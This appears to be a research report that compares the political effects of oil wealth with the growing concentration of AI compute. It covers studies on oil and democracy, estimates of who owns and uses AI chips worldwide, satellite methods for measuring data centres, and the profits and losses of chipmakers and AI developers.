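Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove such differences by following each country over a long period. A country's geography and colonial history do not change from year to year, so they cannot explain why it became more or less democratic after finding oil. Most earlier studies used data starting around 1970, when the main producers had already been exporting for years. Haber and Menaldo collected government accounts going back as far as 1821 for Mexico and Venezuela and calculated the share of each government's revenue that came from oil or minerals.

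They also asked what would have happened without the oil. They pointed out that comparing Venezuela with Denmark assumes Venezuela would have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil, so they compared it with Colombia instead. The two countries had been one until 1830, and when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917, both were poor, racially stratified and authoritarian. Oil supplied less than 1% of the Colombian government's revenue between 1977 and 2003. Yet both countries replaced military rulers with elected governments in the late 1950s, which is hard to explain if oil blocks democracy. Venezuela's democracy later collapsed while Colombia's survived, so whether the comparison supports the claim that oil blocks democracy depends on when it ends.

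Haber and Menaldo found that resource dependence had no general effect on democracy. Their 2011 paper used data from 1800 to 2006, and some of its results suggested a benefit to democracy. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, democracy seemed to decline in only eight as resource income rose. It seemed to improve in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

### What changed in the 1970s

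Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had no proper control group when they compared countries with their own past. Suppose the average democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 20 to 30 in oil states and from 40 to 70 in other countries. Oil states are on average more democratic than before, but oil may still have held them back, since the other countries gained three times as much. In the actual data, both groups became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster.

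Andersen and Ross also argued that a curse could not have shown up in most of the 207 years of data. No country produced oil worth $100 per person, in 2007 dollars, until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Almost every oil exporter in the developing world then nationalised foreign companies' assets, mainly between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

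From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross defined oil producers as countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person, the other dictatorships were five times as likely to become democratic. They then allowed the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model to change at a chosen date. For every date they tried from 1982 to 1990, oil had a significant harmful effect on democracy after that date.

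The size of that effect depends heavily on the model and the date. In one model, a one-standard-deviation increase in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the increase came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross roughly calculate that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation over time in the scores of authoritarian producers after 1984. They think their model understates the effect because it also includes democracies, which oil seems to affect less, but oil is still one influence among many.

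The timing also does not prove that nationalisation was responsible, as Andersen and Ross acknowledge. Oil prices rose sharply in the same decade. Many dictatorships without oil fell in the 1980s and 1990s, which made it easier to see that those with oil were surviving.

Michael Ross has both reviewed this dispute and taken part in it, so support from other researchers matters. Joseph Wright and colleagues found that oil wealth deterred transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that a key part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including all the oil-rich states that never became democratic. Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy. Combining studies makes it less likely that one unusual dataset explains the result,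 but it doesn't correct mistakes the studies share.

### Lasting wealth and sudden windfalls

Some disagreement remains because studies measure different things. Several looked at whether countries became more or less democratic after their oil income changed, and found no change. Others compare countries' oil income over longer periods and find that countries with more of it are less likely to become democratic. Ross thinks both results may be right, since a ruler might need years of high revenue to build a system for rewarding supporters.

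Savings also help explain the difference. Most oil-rich governments keep funds that smooth out their revenue, so they don't have to cut spending as soon as prices fall. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of political survival, such savings help a leader fight off a challenge. In Brazil, by contrast, Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that oil windfalls helped mayors stay in power for only one election cycle, so a brief boom can make rulers popular without making them hard to remove.

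### A general rule or an Arabian exception?

Smith and Waldner accept in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil has political effects, but argue that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, while most African producers made some progress and then stalled. In South-East Asia, Indonesia became a democracy while other producers remained dictatorships.

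Smith and Waldner attribute part of the apparent curse to survivorship bias, which arises when a study includes only the cases that lasted. Suppose small monarchies with oil stayed independent, while larger neighbours absorbed those without it. A list of today's countries would then contain small monarchies with oil but none without it, making it look as though oil had kept monarchs in power. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a political resource curse. They also suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies survive during the wave of democratisation in the late twentieth century.

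Smith and Waldner's examples fit Ross's findings better than their conclusion does. Mexico and Indonesia produced a lot of oil but had large populations, so their oil income per person was modest. Smith and Waldner's correction concerns how states came to exist, and a monarchy that survived because of oil could still use the income to resist later demands for democracy. If they are right, though, the evidence for a general rule depends on a few unusual countries, and political institutions and alliances matter more than the size of the oil income.

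Thad Dunning argues that inequality explains why oil encouraged democracy in Latin America and hindered it elsewhere. In his account, wealthy people in very unequal countries often oppose democracy because they fear that poor voters will take their property. Oil revenue gives the government another way to pay for what voters want, which makes democracy less threatening to the rich.

### Who owns the industry

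Evidence from before nationalisation suggests that oil does little for a ruler when somebody else collects the rent. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal studied five former Soviet states (Russia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) and concluded that oil weakened institutions only where the state dominated the industry. Where private and foreign companies had a larger role, governments were likely to develop stronger systems for taxing and spending. Haber and Menaldo cite an earlier article in which Jones Luong and Weinthal argued that oil has a positive effect on democracy when the industry is privately owned.

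A government needs clear rules and competent officials to tax powerful companies, but it can take the money directly if it owns the oil company. However, five countries that emerged from the same collapsed state are a narrow test of this argument, and none of them has become a stable democracy. Better tax collection can also make an authoritarian government stronger. Private owners can limit a ruler only while they are strong enough to keep what they own, and private ownership may not last. After 2003 the Russian government dismantled the private oil company Yukos, and a state company acquired most of its production.

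### Whether democracy came first

Norway is the usual example of a country that grew rich on oil without damaging its politics. It had been an independent democracy since 1905, long before it discovered oil, and it had a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press. It has saved much of its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry, doubts that countries without such institutions could easily copy Norway.

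Studies of other countries have found similar results. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively high levels of democracy beforehand did not. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2011), Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies. Ross is more cautious, because few democracies are rich in oil, especially outside the OECD.

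Resource income can affect politics even where democracy survives. Ross reviews seven studies of regions and towns in countries with competitive elections, including the United States, India and Argentina, and all seven found that windfalls kept elected officials in office longer. In mineral-rich parts of India, higher world mineral prices also led to more victories by candidates with criminal records. Voters may have been rewarding officials for better services, or officials may have been buying support, but in either case the money made challengers less likely to win.

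### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Even among dictatorships, oil income does not determine how a ruler treats the population. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. They later received similar resource rents, but children's chances of survival differed greatly between them.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
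|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Child mortality fell by 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea. Some of the difference comes from timing, because Oman began exporting oil in the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. But Equatorial Guinea was still doing worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa after more than a decade of high oil income.

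Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast to the threat of revolt. They assume that rulers want first to stay in power and then to keep as much of the money as they can. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over with schools and clinics. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang and a small entourage kept control of the oil wealth and built few state institutions beyond the security services.

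Neither country became a democracy. Qaboos ruled until he died in 2020, and his welfare spending may have helped keep him in power. Drago and Laine consider such concessions unreliable, because a ruler who makes them under threat can return to repression when the threat fades. They expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolt less credible. If they are right, future rulers would have less reason to behave as Qaboos did.

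### What carries over to compute

These studies all concern states, and none measures what companies do with resource income, so applying their results to AI companies is an analogy. Private companies collected most of the oil rent in the developing world before the 1970s, but Andersen and Ross examine only whether oil affected democracy in the producing countries, not how much power the companies had. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, after his government nationalised the assets of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. A company can benefit from political force in this way without governing anyone, and studies of democracy scores are not designed to detect that.

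The oil findings about ownership apply best to governments. Where private companies own the compute, a ruler can live on the rent only by taxing it or taking over the companies. An authoritarian government that nationalised its AI industry would come closer to the cases in which oil did the most harm. A democracy that bought a large stake might resemble Norway if it had similarly strong institutions, but nobody knows whether those institutions would withstand AI income that made up a much larger share of the economy than Norway's oil income does.

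The importance of selling abroad is harder to judge. Foreign buyers of oil do not vote in the exporting country or pay its income tax, while an AI company's domestic customers may do both. The oil studies provide little evidence of how much such customers protect a country, because the measure that best avoids confusing poverty with oil dependence counts all oil produced, including what a country uses itself.

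Oil production needs few workers, whereas AI developers still depend on skilled staff who could resign. If AI eventually replaced them and most other workers, the comparison with oil would understate the danger, because no oil state has gained a new source of income and lost its economic need for workers at the same time.

Chips wear out much sooner than oilfields run dry, but an owner can replace them if suppliers are willing to sell. The evidence on lasting wealth and sudden windfalls suggests that a few years of high AI profits would not entrench a government. The income would have to last long enough for the ruler to save money and build a stable group of paid supporters.

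Compute is also less tied to one place than oil. Even oil companies, which have to drill where the oil is, invest less under governments they distrust. A company can build a data centre in another country, so a ruler known for seizing property would have trouble attracting one. Once the data centre is built, the government has more power over it, because the building and its power supply cannot be moved, but seizing it would not secure the next shipment of chips.

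## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute?

Compute can support a ruler or a company as oil has only if its holder has few competitors. No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so researchers infer ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and photographs of buildings. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because each owns very many data centres. Epoch AI's newsletter put the same shares at about two-thirds and 60%, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

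### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips each customer bought. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and average chip prices to estimate how many chips the company sold, then divides that total among the buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company bought. By their figures, Microsoft accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024, roughly twice as much as Meta.

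These estimates are getting old, so Epoch AI compares them with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still bought 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, those purchases would have been a shrinking share of its investment, which seemed unlikely in a year of rapid AI construction. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also accounts for hyperscalers getting more chips for each dollar, because they pay an estimated 5 to 10% less than smaller cloud companies.

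The last step converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by the number of simple (8-bit) operations it can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for differences in memory and software, which can make one chip more useful than another with the same rated speed.

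Suppose Nvidia sells $100 billion worth of chips at an average price of $40,000, and one customer accounts for 20% of the revenue. That customer has bought 500,000 chips, or 525,000 if a discount gets it 5% more chips for the same money. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the customer has added the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In the example, a share of 18% and a price of $42,000 would give 1.1 million, while 22% and $38,000 would give 1.5 million. Epoch AI reports the middle result as its headline figure and the central 90% of results as the range of uncertainty. It warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is clear which owns more, because some unknowns affect both. If Nvidia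 sold more chips than expected, for instance, both companies probably have more.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publishes enough information to partly check estimates of its fleet. Epoch AI estimated the fleet from CoreWeave's power capacity and calculated that those chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The hyperscalers publish nothing comparable, and estimates of their shares still depend on a few analysts. Even Nvidia has to estimate who ends up with many of its chips, because it sells them through server makers and distributors.

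### The largest owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, well ahead of any other owner. The table shows rounded estimates from the dataset and each owner's share of the total, which is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
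| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 1.0 | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 3.3 | About 16% |

Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million come from its own TPUs, while the other four hyperscalers get most of their compute from Nvidia. Google therefore depends less on Nvidia, though TSMC makes chips for both companies.

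These totals go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's design partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than half of what Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

Some of those chips may belong to Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to receive roughly 600,000 of them in 2026, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic has rented nearly all its compute until now, but it would then own more than Oracle did a year earlier. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales also slipped in the quarter that ended in January 2026, because sales to other customers grew faster. The rise from 63% to 71% may not continue.

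### American and Chinese compute

The seven companies named in the table, all American, together own about 78% of the world's AI compute. Companies also build data centres abroad, so Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. It finds that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself.

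China's share of ownership looks smaller partly because the figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

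The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the median, China's share would rise to about 9%, close to the estimate from customs records. Even at the top of the range, all Chinese companies together would own less compute than Microsoft. They can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules allowed as of early 2026. Neither the ownership figures nor the import figures include these rented chips.

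### Owners, tenants and who decides

Because many AI developers rent their chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
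| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million chips. Chips take weeks or months to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by then. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the running chips. Other chips ran smaller developers' models or the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see on social media.

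OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips and gets nearly the same result from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo could be wrong.

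Outsiders know roughly how much AI compute Google owns but much less about how its managers use it, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. It has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use Google DeepMind's models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind would have about 1.6 million. Its share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

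Several companies can share control of one data centre. At the data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them but owns neither the chips nor the site. Oracle could rent the chips to someone else when its contract with OpenAI ends. But Epoch AI estimates that about half of the Nvidia compute Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to Abilene, and few other customers could rent a site that large.

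In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. xAI, which competes with Anthropic, could weaken it by taking the chips back when the contract allows, but xAI would then lose the income.

Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. In early 2026 one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45% of CoreWeave's revenue. The ownership figures count the chips Microsoft rents from CoreWeave as CoreWeave's, so they understate how much compute Microsoft controls. A developer may also have little control over the chips that run its models. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, for example, Microsoft operates the chips, and OpenAI cannot switch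 them to research.

OpenAI and Anthropic could come to use most of the world's compute while still renting it. Epoch AI imagines that they start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% in five years. The two companies and the owners of the compute would then depend heavily on each other.

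### Measuring a data centre from above

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of a building's cooling system indicates how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then looks for building permits and company statements about them. It estimates each site's power from the cooling equipment and other evidence, and its compute from the power and the likely type of chip.

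*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how to identify large AI data centres in satellite images. Cooling towers appear as clusters of large round fans, and backup generators as rows of thin rectangles beside the main hall. Transformers and power lines show where electricity enters the site, and some sites have their own gas turbines. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because they may occupy ordinary city buildings.

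Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation agrees that the images can't show the chips, but considers satellite imagery useful for rough estimates and for checking companies' claims. At the two sites it studied, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, official announcements and visible activity did not always match. Analysts also depend on owners for some details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in Epoch AI's dataset that bases its count of 110,000 working chips partly on Elon Musk's tweets. The article adds that American state and local laws vary, so some construction records are not public.

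Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia. In June 2025, a satellite image showed coloured marks on some of Building 1's cooling fans. Moving blades leave such marks because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above Building 1's cooling towers but not above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A local government notice later helped date the completion of Building 2.

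By August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Estimating compute from power is less certain than estimating power from fans. Horinger's Huawei chips provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Nvidia chips at Abilene provide about 860. Mistaking one kind of chip for the other would therefore make the compute estimate wrong by nearly a factor of two, even if the power estimate were perfect. Epoch AI also has to estimate how full the buildings are, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district.

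Ownership can be harder to establish than capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another site in Inner Mongolia but names ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, only as the possible owner of the chips.

The method works reasonably well for the Chinese sites researchers have found, but they have found few. Epoch AI's dataset covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, up from 15% the previous November. However, Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. The estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI compute comes from chip sales, so finding another data centre would not necessarily change it. The estimate would be too low if Huawei had made more chips than analysts think.

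### How concentrated is compute?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Akimitsu used to compare the stages of AI production, can also measure how concentrated the ownership of compute is. If one owner has 25% of the world's compute, four others have 11.5% each, and many small owners share the rest, the index is about 25² + 4 × 11.5², or 1,150. This is well below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

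With the actual shares, the five hyperscalers contribute about 1,245 points to the index, and CoreWeave and xAI add about 25, for a total of 1,270. Small owners add almost nothing. Even if one hidden owner held all the remaining compute, the index would rise only to about 1,730.

The same calculation gives a very different result for chip designers. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 65%, and Google's TPUs made up almost 19%. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the rest equally, the index would be about 4,650. Akimitsu's figure of 86% for Nvidia would put the index above 7,400. One likely reason the two Nvidia shares differ is that Google kept its TPUs instead of selling them, so a measure based on sales would leave them out.

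| Shares compared | Index | Equivalent equal holders |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute, by owner | 1,270 | 7.9 |
| Compute used by the five leading developers | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| All AI compute, by chip designer | 4,650 | 2.1 |
| All AI compute, by country where it ended up | 5,300 | 1.9 |

A customer who has a dispute with one cloud company can turn to several others, but most of these companies buy their chips from Nvidia. Nvidia can therefore dictate terms more easily than any single cloud company, though its profit from this depends on its costs and prices. The figure for developers would be somewhat lower if it included Chinese and smaller companies.

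Renting compute is harder than the index for owners suggests. Meta has no cloud business, and Google needs about half of its chips for itself. A developer that wants 300,000 chips in one place can't assemble them from dozens of small suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft received 67% of spending on cloud computing as a whole in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

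Regulators use the 1,800 threshold to protect competition, so a score below it does not rule out political power. Competing companies can still lobby together. The last row is the most relevant to a government. The United States government owns few of these chips, but nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is on US territory, where the government can tax, regulate or seize it.

### What the ownership figures miss

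Epoch AI can't break down the ownership of about a quarter of all Nvidia compute, which it lists as "Other". Small cloud companies that specialise in AI chips may own most of this share. Many of them take part in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote to make their countries more independent. Such projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies usually own the chips, and sales figures don't show how much say the governments have over the chips.

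Some data centres belong to special-purpose companies, which technology firms and outside investors set up to own a single project. xAI shares ownership of Colossus 2 with investors, and Meta will have a similar arrangement for its planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI counts such compute as the technology company's because it wants to know who controls the chips, and it advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. Other owners have pledged their data centres as security for loans. The lenders have little influence while the borrower keeps paying, but they could take the chips if it went bankrupt.

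The dataset has no separate category for governments. "China" covers all companies based there, private or state-owned. Epoch AI places AMD chips designed for scientific computing, which went to customers such as American national laboratories, under "Other". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of large AI clusters was growing while that of governments and universities was shrinking, but it could count only known clusters. If an army bought ordinary Nvidia chips through a contractor and installed them in an unmarked building, the ownership figures would probably include them under "Other", and the satellite survey might miss the building.

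## Who profits from AI compute, and can the profit last?

Google, Microsoft and the other large owners of compute can spend their income from it on politics only if some is left after paying for chips, electricity and staff. Company accounts show that chip suppliers make very large profits, while the best-known AI developers lose money or roughly break even.

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of making the product, and operating profit also subtracts research, sales and administration. Neither figure subtracts the return investors need, so a company can report an operating profit without earning any rent.

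### The suppliers' profits

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, yet it keeps a smaller share of its revenue as profit than the companies further down the chain. It reported a net profit of €9.6 billion on sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, or 29%. TSMC, which uses the machines to make chips, kept about 45% that year. One likely reason is that only a handful of chip manufacturers buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they have bargaining power too.

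Profits from memory chips rise and fall sharply. SK Hynix lost about 9 trillion won in 2023, when the industry had made too many chips, and earned a net profit of about 43 trillion won in 2025, when AI companies wanted more chips than they could buy. This cycle has repeated many times because memory makers build factories during a shortage and then have too much capacity once the factories open.

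Nvidia earns the most from AI compute. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Its gross profit was 74.8% of revenue, which means it charged roughly 300% more than its products cost to make. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the average American company charges 61% more than the cost of producing one more unit. The comparison is rough, because accounting costs differ from the cost of producing one more chip, and Nvidia also has to pay for research. But research and all its other operating expenses came to only $9.2 billion.

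Nvidia's total costs for the quarter were about $38 billion. If competition had limited its operating profit to 20% of revenue, it would have sold the same products for about $48 billion, and its customers would have paid $68 billion less. Some of that difference comes from limited manufacturing capacity rather than Nvidia's market power, because buyers bid up the price of scarce chips whoever designs them. A strong competitor might therefore have taken some of the $68 billion without saving customers much. TSMC and the memory makers could also have taken more of it.

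The hyperscalers' accounts are harder to interpret because they combine AI with advertising, online retail and older cloud services. These companies are very profitable overall, but Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that those building the most data centres were spending most of their operating profits on construction. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares. A company that needs this much outside money is not yet funding itself with income from its compute.

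### The developers' losses

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in those six months, more than half of revenue.

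| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | +77.5 | +67% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 | −176% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | −4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (reported by the press, not filed) | 13.1 | −20.9 | −160% |

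Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge that took no cash out of the company. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on those notes rose as its shares became more valuable.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion spent on short-term compute, which went to the owners of that compute. Without that expense, the same revenue would have produced a profit of more than $4 billion, though Anthropic might have had to turn customers away.

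Before Anthropic published its third-quarter loss, Mowshowitz (2026) called the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He pointed out that more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year, and that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. If growth stopped there, the payments due that year would equal 87% of revenue, not counting salaries.

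OpenAI has not filed public accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, uses figures from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. According to these figures, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI.

A developer has to keep training new models to stay in business, so it earns rent only if it has money left after paying for that training.

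### Does a chip pay for itself?

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $15,000 after running costs in its first year. As newer chips arrive, customers will pay less to use it. The last column of the table shows what four years of earnings are worth on the day of purchase to an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere.

| Yearly fall in earnings | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Value at purchase |
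|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $47,500 |
| 30% | $15,000 | $10,500 | $7,350 | $5,145 | $37,995 | $31,400 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $7,500 | $3,750 | $1,875 | $28,125 | $23,900 |

If earnings fall by 30% a year, the owner receives about $38,000, which is $8,000 more than the chip cost. But most of that gain is the ordinary return on the investment, and only about $1,400 is rent. If earnings halve each year, the chip brings in about $28,100 and the owner loses money. The owner breaks even if earnings fall by about 46% a year.

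In 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip instead rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. With that increase, the owner in the example would earn at least $19,500 in the second year. But new data centres may eventually bring prices back down.

A bad investment can look profitable in a company's accounts for years. An owner who spreads a chip's $30,000 cost evenly over four years subtracts $7,500 from its earnings each year. If the chip earns $15,000 in its first year and half as much each year after that, it shows a profit of $7,500 in the first year, nothing in the second, and losses of $3,750 and $5,625 in the third and fourth. If the owner buys one chip in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, total profit rises from $7,500 to $15,000, $26,250 and $46,875, although every chip will lose money over its lifetime. The losses become visible only when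 purchases grow more slowly. The hyperscalers have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, so their current profits are weak evidence that the chips will pay for themselves.

### Cheaper AI and fast followers

The price of a given level of AI capability falls quickly, but estimates of the speed differ widely. Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI cut prices by 92% in 20 months, which is a four- to fivefold fall each year. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) mentions a claim by the commentator Dave Friedman that the price of a token falls roughly two-hundred-fold a year. Korinek and Vipra followed one developer's prices, whereas much larger figures usually come from finding the cheapest model from any developer that can achieve a particular test score.

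Cheaper tokens do not necessarily make chips less profitable. If the price of a token falls by 80% but a more efficient model lets the same chip produce five times as many tokens an hour, the chip earns as much as before. The model developer's profit is less secure, because customers will pay extra for its model only while nobody else offers one as good.

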